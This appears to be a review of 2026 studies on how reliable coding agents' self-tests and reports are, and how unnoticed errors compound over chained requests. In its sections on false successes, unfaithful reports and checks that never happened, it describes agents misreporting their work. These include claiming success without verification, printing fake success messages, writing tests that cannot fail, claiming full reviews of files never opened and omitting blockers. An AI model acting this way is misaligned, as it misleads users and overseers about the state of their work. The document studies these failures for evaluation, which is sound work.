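In another scaffold, the same model wrote a checker that accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten incorrect ones. This checker was better because the agent hadn't added the unnecessary rule, not because it had tested the checker more broadly. Its own correct examples had also edited only `query.py`. The researchers chose such cases to explain failures they had already seen, so they don't show how common the problem is.

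### Why independence matters

Suppose two checks, A and B, look for the same mistakes. The chance that a mistake escapes both is:

**P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)**

If the checks' errors are independent, A missing a mistake doesn't change the chance that B misses it, so the last term is P(B misses). Two checks that each miss 20% of mistakes would then let through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if B misses three-quarters of the mistakes that A misses, the two together let through 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%, which is only a little better than using A alone. If B misses everything that A misses, they let through the same 20% as A alone.

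A coding agent's first safeguard is its effort to write correct code, and its second is its test. Konstantinou and colleagues studied only programs that were already wrong, so they could directly measure the last term of the formula, the chance that the tests miss a fault when the code is wrong. It was about 0.86 when the model wrote the tests after the code and about 0.75 when it wrote them separately. Even the lower figure is high. The separate tests may have shared misunderstandings with the code, but the researchers had also selected faults that were hard to find.

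Engineers have tried to get independent errors through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program and engineers compare the outputs. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail independently in this way. Programs from the same model were very similar. Those from different models varied more but still failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would.

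A team therefore can't reliably estimate how often two models will both fail by multiplying their error rates. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that correlated failures rule out the ideal case but don't make multiple versions useless. A second version may still be worth having, since going from 20% to 15% in the example above removes a quarter of the escaped mistakes.

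### Ways to make the tests more independent

**Writing the tests first** helps if the model writes them without seeing the new code. The 25% figure comes from tests written that way. Telling an agent to use test-driven development is less effective, and in Luu's experiment it did worse than giving no advice about testing. An agent that writes its tests first can still misread the request, choose easy inputs or change the tests later to suit the code.

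A fresh context prevents the earlier conversation from influencing the tests, but the agent can lose this benefit by opening the source file. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, continuing the old conversation lowered detection by 11.7 points, and showing the code in a new conversation lowered it by 13.2 points. A team that starts a separate agent to write tests therefore needs to withhold the new code as well. The agent will still need the request and enough technical information to call the program, such as function names and inputs.

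Having a different model write the tests may expose errors caused by the first model's misunderstandings. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, having one write the program and the other write tests from the specification. The tester could run a compiled version of the program but couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written feedback to the coder and decided when to submit.

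In one task about a stretchy material, Fable's first program matched a known mathematical solution almost perfectly. Astra tested it with other loads and shapes and found failures, and Fable corrected one calculation in response. Astra then shifted every point on the boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every point inside by that amount too, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this error to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's checks.

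With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. The estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent in the study. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement may have come from using stronger models, because the study didn't run Fable or Astra as a single agent that could execute and revise its code.

Pairing models from two different companies did not prevent every failure, and most of the remaining failures involved mathematics that both models had trouble with, whichever of them wrote the tests. Across both arrangements, with each model taking each role, the pair submitted 16 wrong programs, all of which had passed the tester's final tests. Fifteen of them came from two of the 17 tasks. One task was to write the mathematical functions that describe a particular triangular element, and the other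 was to calculate the bending of a plate with the same kind of element and no ready-made functions. When the researchers supplied those functions for the plate task, both arrangements succeeded every time.

Writing tests from the specification alone keeps an agent from copying the code's behavior into them, and this can help even when the specification is imperfect. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with vaguer or less complete descriptions. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

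But the tests written from descriptions missed three-quarters of the faults in their main experiment. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests detected more faults, though still not reliably, when their expected results came from a written specification. It concluded that people still need to validate those expected results.

People are especially necessary when the request leaves something out. If the shop's owner had asked for 10% off "large orders", one model writing the code and another writing the test might both guess a threshold of 100. The test would then pass whether or not that was what the owner meant. A short list of examples would make the threshold easy to settle, such as an order of 99 costing 99 and an order of 100 costing 90. The owner can check those figures without reading any code, and the agent can then use them as the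 expected results in its tests.

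## How much a passing self-test or a claim of success tells you

When a coding agent stops, its user usually has two signs of how the work went, both from the agent: the result of the last test run and a final message saying that the task is done. Wang and colleagues measured how reliable the first sign is by comparing agents' last test runs with hidden tests on 2,630 pieces of work from FEATUREARC, their benchmark of features that grow in stages.

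### Ten agents and 73 features

Each of the 73 features in FEATUREARC has 2 to 10 stages. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a run of an app and returns an identifier for it. The second adds a command that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets the app take files as input.

At each stage the agent receives a document with the required behaviour and acceptance criteria, along with the exact names, parameters and error messages that other code will depend on. It has up to four hours to write and test its code. Hidden tests then check the stage, but the agent doesn't learn the result. It receives the next request whether or not the code works, and continues in the same session with the files it left. After the last stage, more hidden tests check the whole feature.

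Ten models attempted all 73 features, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and the others in Claude Code. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the share of features that passed the hidden tests at the first stage and as a whole. The last two cover every stage and show the share that passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests when the agent's own last test run was green (passing) or red (failing).

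| Model | First stage | Whole feature | Hidden pass after green | Hidden pass after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% | 57.1% | too few |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 24.7% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
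| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% | 49.6% | too few |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 21.9% | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 19.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All ten | 62.7% | 28.5% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed only 28.5% of whole features, and even Claude Opus 5.5 completed fewer than half. Much of the drop occurs because the chance of failure compounds across stages. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1% of the time. At that rate, about 31% of three-stage features would be completed (0.627 × 0.701 × 0.701). Agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

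Testing only the latest addition would miss some of these failures. In 69 of the 273 runs where the agent passed the last stage, the feature as a whole still didn't work.

Agents seldom recovered from a mistake. They passed the new-behaviour tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. The gap was almost as wide (72.6% against 29.0%) when Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same feature, so harder features don't explain it. The researchers traced 72.9% of failures in later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed an earlier error 50 times and repaired it 34 times, so they were much worse at finding their old mistakes than at fixing them.

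Breaking something that already worked was less common. Among runs whose finished feature passed its tests, 3.3% had damaged other behaviour in the project.

### What a green run is worth

Agents ended 73.8% of all stages with a passing test run, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, barely above the 50.4% pass rate for all stages. Of the stages that ended with a failing run, 45.2% passed the hidden tests. About an eighth of the stages ended with no clear test result.

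The strength of such evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing a result when the work is right, divided by the chance of seeing it when the work is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information. For a green run on FEATUREARC, the calculation is:

**P(green, if correct) = 0.738 × 0.527 / 0.504 ≈ 0.77**

**P(green, if wrong) = 0.738 × 0.473 / 0.496 ≈ 0.70**

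**Likelihood ratio = 0.77 / 0.70 ≈ 1.1**

In the first line, 0.738 × 0.527 is the share of all stages that ended green and were correct. Dividing it by 0.504, the share of all stages that were correct, gives the share of correct stages that ended green. The second line repeats the calculation for wrong stages.

Multiplying the odds that the work is right by the ratio gives the odds after the agent's tests pass. The odds are about even before the test result is known, and a ratio of 1.1 moves them to roughly 53 to 47. If the agent's tests had passed for 95% of correct stages and 19% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 5, and a pass would raise the chance that the work was right from about half to about 84%.

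The ratio is low partly because agents tend to keep working until their tests pass. An agent with a wrong program and weak tests will usually get a pass too, so the final result does little to distinguish good work from bad. Testing can still be useful, because earlier runs can help the agent remove faults. The likelihood ratio leaves out this benefit because it covers only what a user can infer from the final result.

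The figure of 1.1 also pools ten agents and hundreds of stages, which can hide a stronger relationship. For example, if agents wrote more demanding tests for some features than for others, differences between the features could blur the difference between green and red. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the 161 stages on which some agents ended green and others ended red. They calculated each group's pass rate at each stage and averaged the results, which gave 52.9% for green runs and 47.9% for red runs. The signal is still weak, although this comparison removes only the differences between tasks, not those between agents.

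Self-test results were not clearly more informative for the strongest model either. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the hidden tests about as often after a failing run of its own tests as after a passing one, and Kimi K3 passed slightly more often after a failing run. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages with its own tests passing and got about half of them right.

The state of the code at the start of a stage was far more informative than a green run. When the previous stage had passed, 71.3% of green stages were correct, compared with 70.2% of all stages. When it had failed, the figures were 24.5% and 22.6%. So a green run raised the chance of success by only one or two points, while the result of the previous stage changed it by almost 50. Without an independent check of the earlier work, a user can't tell which case applies.

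In FEATUREARC, one missed detail fails a stage, so some of the failed stages may have been nearly right. But the hidden tests don't seem to have required anything the agents couldn't know. Wang and colleagues examined the first failed expectation in 60 stages where the agent had tested every criterion and finished with its tests passing. In 34 cases a specification stated the expectation outright, in 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 from the project's existing code.

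### Red runs that agents explain away

A failing test run at the end of a stage should be a clear warning, but in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent described the failure as unrelated to its change or as one that already existed.

Some of these explanations were probably right. Large projects often contain tests that fail for other reasons, and nearly half of the red stages passed the hidden tests. A simple check is to run the same test on the code as it was when the stage began and see whether it fails there too. Agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Hunyuan 4 Preview, for instance, dismissed 44 of its 46 red results and checked 5 of them.

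Even that check can show only that the agent didn't cause the failure in the current stage. From the second stage on, the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, so a failure that was already there may be a mistake the agent made in the previous stage. To rule that out, the agent would have to check the code as it stood before the first request.

These counts depend on three AI models that read the recorded runs and labelled what the agent did by majority vote. The first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 41 of the 44 dismissals they had in common.

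### Tests that cover every requirement

What the agent's tests covered is a slightly better guide than whether the last run passed. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, and 54.9% of these stages passed the hidden tests. When the checks exercised only some of the criteria, 42.1% passed. Comparing agents on the same stage gives a similar gap, 50.4% against 38.5%.

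A test can exercise a criterion without checking it properly. In the shop example, a test with an order of 150 exercises the discount rule but misses the boundary. The test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100 also exercises the rule, but its expected value is wrong.

In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden tests for new behaviour. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or a partly finished feature in 24.3%. Of all the stages that failed despite tests for every criterion, 62% had inherited a fault from an earlier request, which the agent hadn't noticed and its tests for the new request didn't cover.

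Some mistakes are almost impossible to catch with a self-test. In 228 of the 1,304 stages that failed the new-behaviour tests, the hidden tests couldn't compile with the agent's code, most often because the code left out a required name, declared something twice or used the wrong parameters. Suppose the specification asks for a function called `amount_due` and the agent writes one called `total_due`. Its own tests will call `total_due` and pass, but any program that follows the specification and calls `amount_due` will break. About three-quarters of the missing names were in the specifications the agent had received.

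### Testing a stand-in

Agents also test the wrong part of the program. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks in which a user starts with a rough request and adds to it. The same six researchers created both benchmarks, but in this one the agents ran under three conditions: with all the requirements given at the start, with the requirements given one step at a time, and with the requirements given one step at a time along with reports of anything that failed. Five of the six researchers work at Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models.

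Agents finished 40.3% of the tasks when they had the full specification from the start, 51.6% with step-by-step requests and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. The reports helped, but agents often used them poorly. After a user reported a failed stage, the agent got everything right within two further attempts in only 15.4% of cases. Even when a repair fixed the requirement the user had complained about, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time.

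Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had either not tested the path a user would take through the program or had tested something else in its place. The substitute might be an internal helper function or a stub, which is simplified code that stands in for a real component. In one kind of failure, an internal routine for merging data passed the agent's own test while the live service kept using the old behaviour.

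In the shop, this would mean `amount_due(100)` returns 90 and the test passes, while the checkout page calculates the price somewhere else and still charges 100. More tests of `amount_due` won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to place an order through the checkout page.

The 75.3% figure covers only failed runs. If agents skip testing the path the user takes about as often when they succeed, then knowing that an agent skipped it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular piece of work is right. Skipping it does explain how an agent can test repeatedly, pass every time and leave the user's complaint unresolved. The tasks that no model completed often involved several components that handled the same data inconsistently, and testing one component alone can't detect an inconsistency between them.

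### Failures reported as successes

A silent miss is work that an agent reports as complete although it fails the hidden tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied the same thing outside software development and called it "false success". Most of the data came from tau2-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program then compares the final database with the correct result. For example, an agent might tell an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

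The eight model families in this part of the study failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani classified 616 of the failures (35.6%) as false successes, 753 as honest, and the rest as unclear. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but it used the reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

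A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate email, payment and music apps, then record whether they succeeded. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure is a poor guide to current agents because the models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, and because Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs, which recorded success every time they finished.

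All these percentages are shares of failures. A user who reads a claim of success needs to know how many such claims are false, and that share depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so false successes made up only about 6% of all runs. On harder work, an agent that claimed success after the same share of its failures would make many more false claims. If an agent always reports success, its reports are wrong as often as its work is, and they have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means they give no evidence about whether the work is correct.

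False successes made up 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, compared with 45% or more in the airline and shop tasks. The simulated customer in the telecoms tasks could check the state of things independently. Advani suggests this may discourage false claims, but treats it only as a hypothesis, because a single set of tasks with 15 false successes can't rule out other explanations.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

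The best figures for coding agents in ordinary use come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports that agents had given developers in real sessions against the commands, outputs and messages that came before each one. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it could support. Of these, 57 contained three or more such claims.

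The researchers found no fault with the claims in most reports, and some of the faults they did find were harmless, such as a wrong count of files. An unsupported claim may also turn out to be true. The developers had all chosen to share their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate of faults could be different inside companies.

Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Real edits and passing tests often accompanied the false claim:

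- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so the pull request hadn't changed.
- After a plugin passed a test with a simulated version of the program it belonged to, the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. The user tried it at once, and it hung.
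- Another agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but filtered the output so that only a line with the number of files checked remained. It reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error.

In each case the agent did real work, then claimed a result that didn't follow from it. The 225 tests didn't check where the code went. Someone who reads only the test results in such a report will find them accurate but may still form a false belief about the work.

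Clearing up a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user on average and nearly 13 minutes of agent activity, and these figures cover only the cases that someone noticed.

### Checks that never happened

Sometimes the check itself is missing. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*, describe a small audit of runs by a Qwen model on GitHub issues. They looked at the first nine runs they came across in which the final message claimed that the fix was verified although the agent had run no real check of what the issue asked for. They found two patterns. Some agents ran a script that simply printed a message of success, like this one:

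```python
print("Discount works for orders of 100 or more")
```

Other agents wrote a test that could not fail, because it compared the changed code with its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues chose the nine runs because of the false claims, so the audit can't show how common the patterns are, but it does show what to look for in the log. A message reporting success is not evidence of success unless a failure would have changed the message.

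Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a similar kind of false claim on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

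By this generous standard, agents read every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. In another 409 runs, they claimed a complete review without opening every file. In the remaining runs, they also left files unopened, but admitted it in 152 and did not mention it in 213. Even if agents claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they read every file, more than half of such claims would have been false. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

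A claim to have run tests is easier to confirm than a claim to have reviewed files, because the log contains the test command and its output. But a statement such as "I checked every place that uses this function" is the same kind of claim that Smyth and colleagues tested, and users have similar reason to doubt it.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent's report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

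An omission like this is a particular problem in testing. If an agent can't find the file of sample orders that a test needs, it may skip the test or invent data. The remaining tests pass, and the user can't tell from the report that the most important test never ran.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are much easier to change than a model. The same model may therefore omit more from its reports in another scaffold, unless the team using it adds similar instructions.

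Yang and colleagues suggest that a better report would include the version of the code that the agent checked, the conditions of the check, the output that supports the claim and anything still unchecked. For the plugin that hung, they propose reporting that it started in a test with a simulated program, and that nobody had yet tried it in the real one. The user then knows what the agent achieved and what to try next.

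They also built a tool, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. In Advani's study, older models judged from transcripts whether customer-service tasks had succeeded. They did little better than guessing, apparently because they gave too much weight to a confident closing message. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models. Yang and colleagues' tool only checked whether the log supported each claim, so a report could pass by accurately describing a successful test run even if the tests had missed a fault.

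## What happens when unnoticed mistakes are built on

If nobody notices a mistake in an agent's code, it becomes part of the project, and the next request builds on it. In FEATUREARC, later stages failed far more often after a failed stage, but no feature had more than ten stages. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, followed agents through 20 requests in a row. They also ran separate experiments to test whether later failures come from building on agents' code in general or from the unnoticed mistakes in it.

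### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change that the projects' developers made and wrote tests for. A language model wrote the request from those tests and the developers' notes, without seeing their code. The developers changed 73 lines for the median request. About three-quarters of the requests after the first in each chain depend on a function, class or file that an earlier request introduced.

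BOBA-Bench, like FEATUREARC, runs hidden tests on the project after each request and gives the agent the next request without telling it the result. But BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation for each request, so the agent has no record of earlier requests apart from the code written for them. Ten models attempted every chain of requests eight times.

On average the models completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The study also reports other success rates, which count different things:

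| What counts as a success | Range across models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The project passes every hidden test after request 20 | 39.2–66.7% | 51.4% |
| The same, with no failure at any point on the way | 27.5–55.8% | 39.6% |
| At least one of eight attempts completes the chain | 60.0–83.9% | 70.5% |
| A single request within a chain | 66.2–84.0% | 74.1% |
| A single request taken on its own | not given | 95% |

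The two figures for single requests are easy to confuse. Within a chain, a request counts as complete only if the agent also resolves any test failures left by earlier requests, so an agent gets no credit for adding a feature perfectly if an old fault remains. New failures occurred in only 8.6% of requests. The 95% appears in the study's abstract, and the researchers don't say exactly how they calculated it. It is close to the 93% to 97% of requests that the models completed when they started from the developers' own code.

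### How a small failure rate adds up

As long as a chain had no failures, the chance that the next request would cause one was about 3% to 6%, depending on the model. A failure here means that the agent missed something in the new request or broke something that used to work. If every request fails with the same probability *h*, the chance of getting through all 20 without a failure is:

**P(no failure in 20 requests) = (1 − h)²⁰**

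If 3% of requests fail, the formula gives a chain of 20 requests a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of having no failure. At 6%, the chance is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. For every model, the formula came within three percentage points of the actual share of first attempts that had no failure. For 90% of chains to have no failure, an agent could fail only about one request in 190.

The formula doesn't predict how many chains end with working code, because agents repair some of their mistakes before request 20. Those repairs explain most of the gap between the 39.6% and 51.4% in the table.

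Some of the failures were caused by the hidden tests, which sometimes required more than the request said. One AI model labelled the 4,787 failed requests in the first attempts, and another reran the 1,733 that looked doubtful or that the first model couldn't explain. The second model attributed 795 of them to the tests, about one in six of all the failures. If the same share applied to the first failure in each chain, the failure rates would drop to between 2.5% and 5%, and between 36% and 60% of chains would have no failures.

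There are other reasons not to apply the percentages directly to a company's codebase. Language models wrote the requests and checked them against the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed the requests yet. Every project is in Python, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. The hidden tests also can't detect damage to behaviour they don't cover. These limits matter less when the researchers compare two starting points for the same request, since both use the same text and tests.

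### What breaks, and what stays broken

In 38.5% of first failures, the agent did everything the new request asked but broke older behaviour, so someone who tested only the new feature would have accepted the work. Of all first failures that broke older behaviour, 85.4% broke something the agent had built for an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests back.

One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how it behaves. Each one, used alone, had to register the function as a command, and GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 was to make the decorators work when stacked on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for older expectations, found that the decorators had been added in the latest commit, and concluded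 that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". But that commit was its own work on request 8. The agent then changed two of the decorators so that they no longer registered a command by themselves. The tests it could see for that part of the project passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

The agent had little chance of knowing what request 8 had required, because BOBA-Bench never adds the hidden tests to the project, although a development team normally would. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests where the agent could run them. For the two models with clean results, success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points.

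Outdated tests can also mislead an agent. In a chain from lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, Claude Fable 5 noticed two failing tests that were unrelated to its request. They expected a colon that the agent had been told to leave out in earlier requests. The agent added the colon to the program's output, which broke behaviour from two earlier requests, and reported "All 87 tests pass". The developers had corrected these tests, but the benchmark kept the corrections hidden. A later request restored the correct output.

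Only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. By request 20, agents passed the new request's own tests in 84% to 94% of the chains of requests that got that far, but 29% to 55% of those chains also contained an older failure.

The agents' own tests gave almost no warning of mistakes. Agents ran tests before 97% of 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. The likelihood ratio was about 1.04, so a pass was even weaker evidence of correct code than on FEATUREARC, where the ratio was about 1.1. In at least 43 of 300 missed mistakes from a related set of runs, the agent submitted its work even though the last mention of a test in its own output showed that test failing, and the same test later failed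 in the hidden check.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone had checked it

By request 12, say, the code an agent is working on differs from the developers' code because an agent wrote much of it and because it may contain mistakes that nobody has found. Cuadron and Gupta tested these two differences separately.

To test whether it matters who wrote the existing code, the researchers compared two versions of the same project, one written by its developers and the other by the agent, which retried each request until its code passed. Both versions had passed all the hidden tests up to that point. Each model then attempted the same next request on both. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged 1 point lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The comparison covers only code that the agent eventually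 got right, so it may leave out the parts of projects that agents find hardest.

To test the effect of an unnoticed mistake, the researchers took cases where an agent had submitted work with a mistake and let it continue as if the work had passed. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake could not count twice. Across five models, the next request failed 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed.

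This difference exaggerates the harm, because a request that follows a mistake may simply be harder. The researchers therefore gave three of the models the same requests again, this time starting from the developers' code at that point in the chain:

| Model | Failures after a passed request | Failures after a missed mistake | Same requests, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
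| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, which suggests that a missed mistake raises the failure rate by about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. Harder requests account for about half of Fable 5's original gap and none of Kimi K3's. Fable 5's remaining 9 points could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the runs after a mistake continued an existing conversation, while the runs from the developers' code started new ones. But starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not reduce failures for any of the three models tested this way, two of which are in the table.

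Failures became more common as mistakes accumulated. The five models failed 8% to 12% of requests when the project had no known mistakes, and 28% to 39% when it had two. Some of this increase must come from the difficulty of the chains, since an agent makes more mistakes in projects it finds hard.

### Agent-written code that passes its tests

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler design in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The researchers tested five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

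Agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Both runs began the first task with identical code, so any difference there would be due to chance. On that task, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the run where agents went on to build on their own code.

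In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task before the new one began. In about a quarter of these cases, the agent had produced no usable code change for the previous task. Agents almost never fixed the earlier failures, and only 1.9% of these runs ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when the agent did the same tasks from the developers' code. Agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often.

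A mistake can spread from one task to the next, as it did in unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes between files. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a list as a string of text. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task asked for the same ability in another part of the library. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own earlier code, it found the faulty method, reused it and failed.

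When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents completed 56.6% of tasks when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. A task counted as complete only if the earlier tests still passed. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, which could have masked a disadvantage, and the result hardly changed.

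Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a disadvantage to building on an agent's code even when that code had passed its tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns a benchmark task into two steps. They delete the bodies of some functions and ask an agent to rewrite them, keeping the result only if it passes all the old tests and doesn't already solve the benchmark's original issue. An agent then tries to solve that issue twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the developers' version. They applied this to 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages, with four models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

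Agents did worse on agent-written code than on the developers' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The differences ranged from 13.1 points lower to 6.2 points higher, although the largest gain came from a set of only 16 tasks. In 454 cases an agent succeeded on only one version, and in 64.3% of those it was the developers' code.

Changes in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors helped explain where the agents' code caused trouble, while the usual measures of messy code, such as length and complexity, did not. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the run on the developers' code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. In the shop, the developers' `amount_due` might stop with an error if an order has no total, while the agent's version treats the total as 0. Both versions pass every test that uses a real total, but a later feature that relies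 on the error would work with the developers' version and fail with the agent's. An AI judge connected the failing test to such a change in about a fifth of the cases it examined, so these changes account for only part of the problem.

The table compares the three studies. Each figure is the difference in success on the next task, relative to starting from the developers' code.

| Study | Agent's code passes the earlier tests | Agent's code contains a known failure |
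|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | 1 point lower on average | 9 to 19 points lower |
| Pan and colleagues | 1.4 points lower, within chance | 7.6 points lower |
| Patel and colleagues | 13.1 points lower to 6.2 higher | not measured |

Older models may partly explain why Patel and colleagues found greater harm. Their selection of cases may also have made the agents look worse, because it removed every case in which the agent's rewritten function already solved the next issue, and some of those may have been its best work. They also ran each combination only once, without a check on luck like the one in SWE-Maintain. The two newer studies are therefore better evidence about current agents, and both suggest that a missed mistake does more harm than having an agent write the code.

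Code that passes its tests can still be a poor foundation for later work. In SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make parse_crontab, a library for scheduling jobs, work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined a replacement that worked throughout the file, while the agent changed only the calls that the task involved. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code in the project used `xrange` again, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version. The comparison favours the developer, since the people who wrote the later code were working with the developer's version. But a team that adds agents to an existing project may have the same problem if its programmers rely on conventions that no test checks.

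### One message from outside

A missed mistake does less harm if someone reports it before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much an agent gains from being told only that its work failed. Whenever hidden tests for the chain's requests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent got one more try in a new conversation. It received the original request again and a message saying that external verification had failed, but not why. The next request followed whether or not the repair worked.

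Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request was 8% to 30% without the message and 28% to 60% with the message and the extra try.

The repairs also caused damage. The share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it had to work out the code's purpose again before it could safely make changes.

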